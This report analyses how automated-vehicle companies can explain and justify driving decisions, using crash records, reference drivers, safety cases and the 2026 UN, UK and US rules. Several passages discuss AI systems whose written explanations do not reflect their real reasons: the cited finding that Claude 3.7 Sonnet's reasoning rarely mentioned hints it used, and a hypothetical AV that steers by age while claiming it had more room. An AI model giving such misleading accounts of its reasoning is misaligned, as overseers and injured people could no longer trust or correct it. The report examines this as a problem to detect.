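Defending a single decision requires the kind of detail that Tesla redacted from its crash reports. Suppose an AV has hit the child beside the parked van at 4.3 m/s, and her parents want an explanation. The company needs a record of what the software detected and when, which other trajectories it could have taken, and why it selected the one it took. It also has to compare the AV with a good driver, because the record could accurately explain the decision without showing that it was a good one.

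### What the recorder keeps

The European Commission's 2022 regulation lists 17 kinds of event that an ADS must record, including the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a system failure. For each event, the ADS stores the type, the date, time and position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. The Commission's 2026 amendment did not change this list.

For the parked-van crash, the record would probably contain two main entries, one for the start of emergency braking and one for the collision. The list doesn't include camera images, detected objects or the trajectories that the planner rejected. Recorded times need to be accurate only to within a second, and the impact comes 1.3 s after the child appears, so the entries couldn't show whether the AV began braking after 0.2 s or after most of a second. Driving past a van at 13 m/s isn't a recordable event,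 so the record would have no entry for the decision that most needs defending.

Many cars also carry an event data recorder, which stores measurements from around the time of a crash. The UN rules for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, leave out location, date and time. A bigger gap, according to Chen and Hynd (2025) in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, is that the recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so they may miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The parked-van crash would barely slow the AV, so it wouldn't set off an airbag.

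Chen and Hynd, of the British research company TRL, advised on a better recorder for a new UN regulation on automated driving. The recorder would add continuous data on the vehicle's motion and its sensors around events such as collisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *DSSAD guidance document*). A correction proposed in April 2026 would require images from 7 s before such an event to 7 s after it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The regulation is still a draft, and it won't bind countries that object to it (United Nations, 2026).

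At 13 m/s, the AV travels about 90 m in the 7 s before impact. Images from those seconds would show the van, the street and roughly how fast the AV was going, which is most of what the parents need to challenge its speed. They wouldn't show how the software interpreted the scene or which trajectories the planner rejected. To recover those, engineers have to rerun the same software on the same sensor data, and usually only the company can do that.

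### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) underneath it. Cruise later said in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact.

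Cruise had to defend two decisions. It had a reasonable case on the first impact because another driver had caused that impact, although Koopman has argued that AVs should respond sooner to an accident developing in the next lane. Pulling over was much harder to defend. It often makes sense after a minor crash, because a stopped car blocks traffic, but not when someone is under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

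An EU-style event record would have shown a detected collision, a minimal risk manoeuvre and then a minimal risk condition. The EU rules require that sequence after a crash, but the record would not have shown that a person was under the car.

Cruise had video of the dragging, but its staff didn't mention the second movement when they met regulators the day after the crash. Cruise's lawyers later reported that staff had meant to show the video instead of describing what happened, and that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen footage only up to the first stop, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

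A video that ended at the first stop would have supported a fairly good defence, but of the wrong decision. Whoever chooses where the recording starts and ends can therefore control which decision people argue about.

### Replaying the crash with another driver

The same problem affects comparisons with human drivers. Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), is a model of a sober, alert person who never looks away. This is a more demanding standard than the average driver.

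The model's reaction time depends on how the conflict develops. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), Engström and colleagues at Waymo assume that drivers expect traffic to develop in a certain way and react once they have enough evidence that it won't. Drivers therefore take longer to recognize a threat when the car ahead slows gradually than when it brakes hard. Using recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, the researchers identified when each conflict began to show and when it had become clear, and used the interval between the two to predict when people reacted. Another part of the model determines how the driver then brakes or steers.

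Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, applied the model in 2022 to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which one driver had to respond to another's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent. Waymo built both the software and the NIEON standard. The set of crashes was also small, so the results are better evidence that the software matches an attentive human than that it outperforms one.

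The model driver sometimes crashes in the replay too, which shows only that it couldn't avoid a crash from the chosen starting point. Suppose a simplified reference driver needs 0.75 s to start braking and then brakes as hard as the AV. At 13 m/s, with the child 12 m ahead, it covers 9.75 m before braking and hits her at 11.5 m/s. The AV's maker could truthfully say that an attentive human would have hit her much harder. But if the replay starts a few seconds earlier, with a driver who slows to 9 m/s because of the van, that driver stops in 11.8 m and doesn't hit her.

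This is the main weakness of Waymo's claim that an attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 mph, when its car did so at under 6 mph. If both started at 17 mph and braked at 8 m/s², braking about a quarter of a second later would explain the human's higher speed. That delay is entirely plausible, so Waymo may well be right about reactions. But its public statement didn't give the inputs, such as when the child first became visible, and a small change in them would noticeably alter the result.

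We can use the same assumptions to roughly quantify the critics' objection that the car was going too fast for a school at drop-off time. If the AV began braking 0.2 to 0.5 s after the child appeared, a human driving at about 14 mph would have hit her no harder than the AV did, and one driving at about 13 mph would have stopped in time. The AV's faster reaction therefore offset roughly 3 mph of extra speed. The car had just left a 15 mph school zone, so a human driver could plausibly still have been going that slowly.

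Reference drivers also help less when people's interests conflict. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that the UN's benchmark scenarios are ethically straightforward, because everybody gains when a driver avoids the collision. A faster reaction doesn't settle whether a car should cross a solid line to pass a cyclist, so the company needs to give a reason for the car's decision.

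### Finding the reason in a neural network

If engineers wrote a speed limit for passing parked vans, they can look it up after a crash and argue about it. An end-to-end model may contain nothing comparable. Millions or billions of learned weights together turn images into a trajectory, and no single number has to represent the chance that a child is behind the van. Even if engineers saved every calculation, they might not find a reason they could give the child's parents.

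According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, Japan reports broad agreement among governments and industry that explainability and root-cause analysis matter for end-to-end systems, but that these systems shouldn't be a special case. Japan wants to explore using explainability to find and correct the causes of failures. This work could lead to changes in the UN regulation.

Engineers can also look for causes by removing the van from the recorded images and running the network again. If the planned speed rises from 10 to 13 m/s, the van affected it. They can then replace the van with a builder's skip that hides just as much of the pavement. If the planned speed is still higher than 10 m/s, the network was probably responding to vans and not to hidden space. Such tests aren't conclusive, because an edited image may contain oddities that affect the network. Engineers also need the original sensor data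 and the exact software version to run them, and the EU list requires only the version.

### Vehicles that state their reasons

Some newer driving models write an explanation before they act. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, released in 2025, first produces a short text linking what it has detected to a manoeuvre, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is near the crossing. It then produces a trajectory. NVIDIA reported that the model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. Further training by trial and error improved the agreement between text and trajectory by 37 per cent.

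Agreement makes the explanations more useful, but it doesn't show that the text caused the trajectory. A network could recognise a familiar scene, then produce the usual manoeuvre and a matching sentence independently. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested this by training several driving models to reason in words before planning. Removing the reasoning barely changed their planning, but removing information about the vehicle's motion and route made it much worse. The researchers suggest that the reasoning was a by-product of training. Other models may behave differently, so a company that relies on such texts in its defence should run the same test on its own models.

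Language models outside driving have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

An explanation is easier to check when it cites an outside source. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DriveReg, a system that looks up traffic law. One model describes the scene from camera images and writes a search query. The system uses the query to retrieve relevant passages from local laws, driving manuals and court cases. A language model judges whether each possible action is legal and whether it follows safety advice, citing the rules it applied. The system keeps only the actions that pass both tests.

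Cai and colleagues tested it on scenarios from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles. In invented cases involving three or more rules or unusual local ones, it judged legality correctly 99 per cent of the time and safety 94 per cent. Retrieved rules also improved the accuracy of most other models the team tried, particularly in the hard cases. This is some evidence that the cited law affects the verdicts.

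A lawyer can check whether a cited rule exists and applies, but she can't tell from the citation what the system overlooked. If the scene description omits the parked van, the search may not retrieve the advice about hidden pedestrians, and the explanation will look complete without it. DriveReg's actions are also very coarse. It can choose to go forward at the current speed, faster or slower, but it doesn't choose between 10 and 13 m/s, which is the choice the child's parents want explained.

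### Checking a trajectory against people's reasons

A company can also check whether a trajectory serves the people it affects, regardless of what produced it. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor that makes this check during the trip. The supervisor draws on a theory of "meaningful human control", according to which an automated system should respond to the reasons of the relevant people.

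In their simulation, an AV is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. The supervisor scores three parties from 0 to 1. The policymaker wants the AV to stay in its lane, the cyclist wants space and dislikes a car following closely for long, and the driver wants to arrive. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner must look for a new trajectory, and it may then relax the ban on using the oncoming lane.

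After 11.5 s, the driver's score fell below the threshold and the AV overtook the cyclist. It finished the route in 18 s, compared with 35 s for an AV without a supervisor that stayed behind the cyclist. The scores also provide a readable explanation for overtaking, that the driver had waited too long. The team stresses that the supervisor only prompts a new plan and doesn't decide whose reason should take priority.

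The explanation is only as good as the formulas behind the scores. The policymaker's score is

e^(0.2d)

where d is zero at the centre line and becomes more negative as the AV moves into the oncoming lane. Halfway across an oncoming lane 3.5 m wide, d is −1.75 m and the score is 0.705. The AV could drive along the middle of the wrong lane indefinitely without the policymaker's score triggering a new plan. Other safety checks should prevent that, but a score above 0.7 clearly doesn't mean that a policymaker would be satisfied.

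*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) goes further by ranking four trajectories by a weighted sum of the scores. In three, the vehicle overtakes the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and in the fourth it stays behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last.

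Oddly, a method meant to include the cyclist's reasons favours the closest pass, probably because of its formulas. If the cyclist's comfortable distance is 8 m, as in the supervisor study, a car passing at 1 m scores 0.25 for safety and one passing at 2 m scores 0.30. Moving the first metre across the centre line lowers the policymaker's score by 0.18, more than three times the cyclist's gain. A cyclist would surely value that extra metre more highly.

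Small changes in the weights also changed which trajectory won. To discourage designers from ignoring anyone, the team multiplies the total by a balance factor that falls as the weights become unequal. But for any given weights, the factor is the same for all four trajectories, so it can't change their order, except to make them all tie at zero when someone's weight is zero. Designers can use it as a warning about the weights, but it doesn't protect the cyclist.

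In the team's interviews, 18 AV experts discussed a commuter whose AV is behind a cyclist, with a double yellow line and an empty opposite lane. They consistently put safety first and were more flexible about traffic law. That supports crossing the line when it is safe, but it doesn't establish how much weight each priority should get, and experts may misjudge how a close pass feels to a cyclist.

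Suryana and colleagues define reasons as considerations that justify an action, rather than motives. Their method can therefore help show that a trajectory was justifiable, but it can't show why the planner chose it. They also suggest working backwards from a trajectory to the weights that would have selected it. After a crash, many sets of weights might fit the trajectory, and a company could present the most flattering set as the one its planner used.

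### Does a good record justify a bad choice?

When the reasons for a decision are hard to find, a company may prefer to cite its safety record. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, which is a strong reason to allow them on the road. But that record doesn't justify a particular choice if the company could have chosen differently and kept the good record.

Suppose human drivers injure 40 people per 100 million miles and an AV fleet injures 10, three of them beside parked vans. A new version that passes vans more slowly would injure eight, one of them beside a van. The fleet's record is excellent, but it doesn't justify the higher speed, because the slower version would injure fewer people. Now suppose the slower version also causes more rear-end crashes, which raise its total to 13. If the injuries are about equally serious, the company has a good defence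 of the higher speed, even to somebody hit beside a van.

Neither answer uses the number 40. The company needs to compare its software with the best alternative available to it, and comparing the software with human drivers is not a substitute.

Learned software makes the comparison harder, because retraining a network to slow down beside vans may also change its behaviour at junctions. A company that has tried such retraining and measured worse results overall has a much better defence than one that never tried. It would still have to explain why it didn't use a simpler remedy, such as a separate speed cap or keeping its cars away from schools at drop-off time.

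### The right choice for the wrong reason

Suppose an AV slows to 10 m/s beside the van and stops before reaching the child. Its written explanation is that a pedestrian might be hidden. Tests later show that the network slows for white vans and ignores dark ones, because the human drivers in its training data happened to do the same. Slowing down was still the right choice in that situation.

Negligence law usually treats human drivers similarly. A court asks whether the driver behaved as a reasonable person would have, so someone who drove slowly past the van only because he was admiring the houses wasn't careless about his speed.

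But anyone who believes the false explanation will expect the AV to slow down beside a dark van or a skip in future, and it won't. A company that knows this and still offers the written reason is misleading people, even if every choice it has had to defend so far was good.

Sometimes the real reason for a choice makes it wrong. In discrimination cases, an employer can have good grounds for dismissing someone and still lose if the true motive was race. The EU's ban on weighing people's lives by personal characteristics seems to call for the same approach. Suppose an AV can't avoid endangering one of two pedestrians and steers towards the older one, and its written reason is that there was more room on that side. If the network was actually responding to age, the extra room is no defence. Investigators could test this by editing the recorded images to make the older pedestrian look young and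 running the software again. If the AV then steers the other way although the room hasn't changed, the written reason wasn't the real one.

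## What must a company show before its vehicles drive without a human?

Regulators increasingly want companies to write their defence before any crash happens, in a structured argument called a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms wrote safety cases long before AV companies did.

### A safety case for parked vans

A company whose AVs drive on residential streets might include the following in its safety case.

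| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On residential streets in daylight, the AV poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles. |
| Argument | The ADS passes parked vehicles at no more than 10 m/s and brakes within 0.2 s of a pedestrian appearing, so it stops within 8.3 m. Pedestrians very rarely appear closer than that. |
| Evidence | 3,000 track tests with a child-sized dummy, brake tests, and records of the fleet's speed beside parked vehicles |
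| Assumptions | The brakes slow the AV by 8 m/s every second. A pedestrian steps out less than 8.3 m ahead at no more than one parked vehicle in 100 million. |
| Rebuttals | The road may be wet. The ADS may not treat a builder's skip as something that can hide a child. |

A reviewer can challenge each row. Even if the ADS never reacted late in the 3,000 track tests, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the ADS reacts late less than once in 1,000 times, and only in conditions like those on the track. If rain reduces braking to 5 m/s², the AV needs 12 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the argument fails on wet roads. The company could exclude wet roads from the ODD, or slow the AV to 8 m/s in the rain, which shortens the stopping distance to 8 m. It could answer the rebuttal about skips by applying the speed limit beside anything that hides the pavement and testing whether the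 AV obeys it.

The company's assumptions also include a choice about how much risk to accept, and track tests can't show whether that choice is reasonable. If its fleet passes a million parked vehicles a day, the company expects that about once every 100 days one of its vehicles will meet a pedestrian it can't stop for.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, did much to bring safety cases into the AV industry. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists hazards, good practices and known mistakes, and a company has to address each one in its safety case or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. The standard sets no speed limits or pass marks, but it does call for safety performance indicators, measurements that would expose a false claim or assumption once the vehicles are in service. These are important because the standard's list is finite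 and will omit some hazards. Here the company could count, as one such indicator, how often pedestrians appear less than 8.3 m ahead.

### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among their supporters. The rules come in two versions because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 suits places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates and says each country decides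 whether and how to use them.

Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement in a notification dated 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would then enter into force on the day of its adoption, except for parties that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it from that date. No. 185 therefore can't take effect as soon as UN News expected for the new rules, about a month after the June vote.

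NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to a separate 1998 agreement should start working some or all of No. 26 into its national rules. A country that finds it can't must explain why in writing.

Both versions require a manufacturer to have:

- a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service, which auditors inspect
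- results from simulation, track tests and real roads, with evidence that the simulations are credible
- a safety case
- a system for monitoring the vehicles in service and reporting problems to the authorities

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

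The rules also cover how the AV drives in nominal, critical and failure situations. The January 2026 draft requires an ADS in ordinary traffic to obey traffic law, respond to relevant objects and events, react properly to emergency vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the draft as requiring that the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must "aim to mitigate its severity". If a failure or the edge of the ODD prevents the ADS from continuing safely, it must reach a minimal risk condition. A June amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to describe how the ADS handles failures, for example with backup systems or by switching off some functions.

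After a collision, the AV must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. This would have ruled out the manoeuvre in which the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objects that help may take a long time to arrive in some places. Taken literally, the clause would also keep an AV on a railway crossing after a minor collision, so it may need an exception.

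The clause on severity clearly requires the AV to brake for the child beside the van. It is less useful if protecting her puts the cyclist in more danger, because it doesn't specify whose injuries to reduce. The EU's existing rules at least forbid weighing people's lives by personal characteristics.

The Alliance would also prefer a ban on unreasonable risk to the ban on causing collisions, which it calls unachievable because sensors' views get blocked, people behave unpredictably and cars take time to stop. That claim seems overstated, since an AV that brakes as hard as it can for somebody it had no reason to expect hasn't caused the crash in the ordinary sense. But whether an AV has broken the ban then depends heavily on what "cause" means. A regulator could argue that the AV caused the parked-van crash by driving at 13 m/s, and the manufacturer could argue that the child did.

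Two proposals for the official guidance could support opposing arguments here. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises one that would stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, partly because an AV can't always avoid road users who suddenly appear. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises another that would name children among the objects relevant to safety, because nobody can expect them to behave predictably. A manufacturer could cite the first in its defence after hitting the child. Her parents could reply with the second, arguing that a company that knows children are unpredictable should plan for one behind the van.

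The guidance can explain the rules but can't add obligations. The forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### As safe as a competent and careful driver

Under the UN rules, an ADS has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Suppose these drivers cover a tenth of all miles but have half of all injury crashes. An AV that only matches the average would then have 1.8 times as many injury crashes per mile as the other drivers.

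Nobody has measured the competent and careful driver. Under a guidance proposal discussed in July 2026, the phrase describes a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it, taking national differences into account. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, use a behaviour-based approach or combine several methods, and no single approach is presumed better than the others. They should also take care in choosing and processing any data on human drivers. The UK had made a similar but shorter proposal in May.

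The choice of approach can determine whether an AV passes. An AV doing 13 m/s beside the van looks much safer than a reference driver who starts at the same speed and reacts more slowly. Waymo's NIEON comparisons broadly work this way. A behaviour-based approach could instead start from what competent and careful drivers do, which might include slowing to 10 m/s wherever a child could be hidden, and the same AV would then fail. A manufacturer that has already built the AV therefore has a reason to prefer the comparison with a reference driver.

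Carmakers and consumer advocates both dislike how vague this comparison is. Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, accepts it as a general idea but wants objective criteria as well. The Alliance wants more research before the comparison becomes a legal requirement, and would rely on "absence of unreasonable risk" in the meantime. That phrase has the advantage of already being in American vehicle-safety law, but it's no easier to measure. An engineer may find it easier to imagine how a careful driver would pass a van than to work out what makes a risk unreasonable.

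Like the legal duty of reasonable care, the standard at least applies to situations that nobody foresaw, such as the puddle beside the bus queue. But an AV manufacturer writes the first draft of the definition it will be judged by, which a driver accused of carelessness doesn't get to do.

Before approval, the manufacturer also decides which situations to examine. Its safety case has to cover those that are "reasonably foreseeable", and the Alliance complains that without a benchmark for how many scenarios are enough, the test space is effectively infinite. Coverage statistics can inform the decision to stop looking, but the manufacturer still has to judge when it has examined enough. The standard therefore restrains a manufacturer only if somebody else is able and willing to reject that judgment.

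What the assessors check also matters. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed a requirement for anticipatory driving in a draft EU act but pointed out that the act didn't explicitly include it in the assessment. For the child behind the van, anticipation matters more than anything else the AV does. The UN rules may have similar gaps. In September 2026 the UK reported that some requirements in No. 185 lacked specific assessment provisions, and that some assessment provisions had no matching requirement.

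### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same comparison. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised AVs should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. AVs could meet the first aim but not the second. For instance, if cheap robotaxi rides replaced train journeys, crashes might increase overall even if every robotaxi drove well.

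Before the Act, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales consulted on three possible safety standards. An AV would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some people thought all three were too low. Others raised the fair distribution of risk. None of the three standards guarantees this, because an AV could injure as many people in total as a careful driver while injuring more cyclists and fewer passengers.

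The British system gives companies a strong reason to be honest. A company is legally responsible for how each authorised AV drives, and it commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they need. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on the safety principles and planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The more detailed the principles are, the less room manufacturers will have to define "careful and competent" themselves.

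The US has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have reported on their AVs and used independent assessors in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. The Alliance had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most companies.

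NHTSA plans to identify the behavioural competencies an AV needs and write tests for them, Claims Journal reported in July 2026. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said he wanted manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The agency will first ask for public comment, and officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency crews. The comment period for the guidance runs until 31 July 2027.

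Tests would address the complaint about measurement, since an AV either stops or doesn't when a dummy steps out 12 m ahead of it. But a company can train its software for a published test, and an AV that slows for the agency's white test van may not slow for a skip. A safety case can cover the skip, but two reviewers may disagree about whether its argument is good enough.

A regulator should probably read the safety case first and then choose tests that the company couldn't predict. The UN rules let each country decide whether to run confirmatory tests. The Alliance objects that the draft doesn't define the test scenarios precisely, but some imprecision is useful because a company can't prepare specially for a scenario it doesn't know about.

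China has added more detail of its own. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the country published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Who checks the company's argument?

A company writes its safety case when it wants to launch a product, and people trying to show that something is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. The safety case for the British air force's Nimrod aircraft missed a serious fire hazard. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades, and that this assumption had undermined the work on the safety case. A company with 200 million successful miles could easily make the same mistake.

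The obvious remedy is a reviewer whose job is to look for rebuttals. The draft UN rules call for independent review, but the Alliance points out that they don't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications the reviewer needs, or who is responsible if an approved safety case proves wrong. The Alliance wants reviewers from a separate part of the same company to count as independent. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment because safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations".

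Under No. 185, an approval authority also assesses the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale, so the company doesn't make the final decision. The American system has no such step. The Alliance argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft requires. If that's true, authorities should hire more engineers and approve AVs more slowly until they have them, rather than leave the judgement to the manufacturer.

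Secrecy makes outside criticism harder. The Alliance says a safety case reveals years of engineering work that competitors would like to see. It also worries that American courts could force companies to hand over their safety analyses, and it wants to prevent claimants from using them as admissions. This concern is fair because engineers who expect their doubts to be read out in court may stop writing them down, and a safety case that omits them is of little use. But the injured child's parents need to know what the company assumed about children behind vans. The Alliance accepts that companies could publish redacted versions. These should include the assumptions, since a competitor learns little from knowing that an AV passes vans at 10 m/s.

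The other main reply to critics is that the company must keep checking its argument after launch. The draft UN rules require it to notify the authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report on significant ones soon afterwards, and describe broader trends periodically. It must also report failures to meet the driving requirements, which include obeying traffic law. It would presumably have to report a robotaxi that drove past a stopped school bus, even if nobody was hurt. Consumer Reports wants American crash reports to include the distance driven, whether the AV was outside its ODD, and whether remote staff were involved.

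Companies can also look for warning signs before anyone crashes. The European Commission tested possible indicators on recordings of human drivers in the US, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash about 88 per cent of the time, and the time left before a collision at current speeds would identify it about 83 per cent of the time. Neither measure would show that an AV was passing parked vans too fast, because there is nothing in front of the AV to measure until a child steps out.

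The company has to monitor the assumption in its safety case that a pedestrian will appear less than 8.3 m ahead at one parked vehicle in 100 million. Suppose the fleet passes 200 million parked vehicles and this happens six times instead of the expected two. If the assumption were correct, the chance of six or more would be less than 2 per cent. The company should therefore revise the safety case, and probably the speed, even if all six pedestrians jumped back unhurt.

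When the software changes, the 3,000 track tests are evidence only about the old version. The Netherlands has suggested that authorities audit how companies develop and change their AI models, instead of approving each new version. This would suit a fleet that gets new software every two weeks. But a company could follow all its procedures and still release a version that no longer slows down beside skips, and an auditor who checked only the procedures wouldn't notice.
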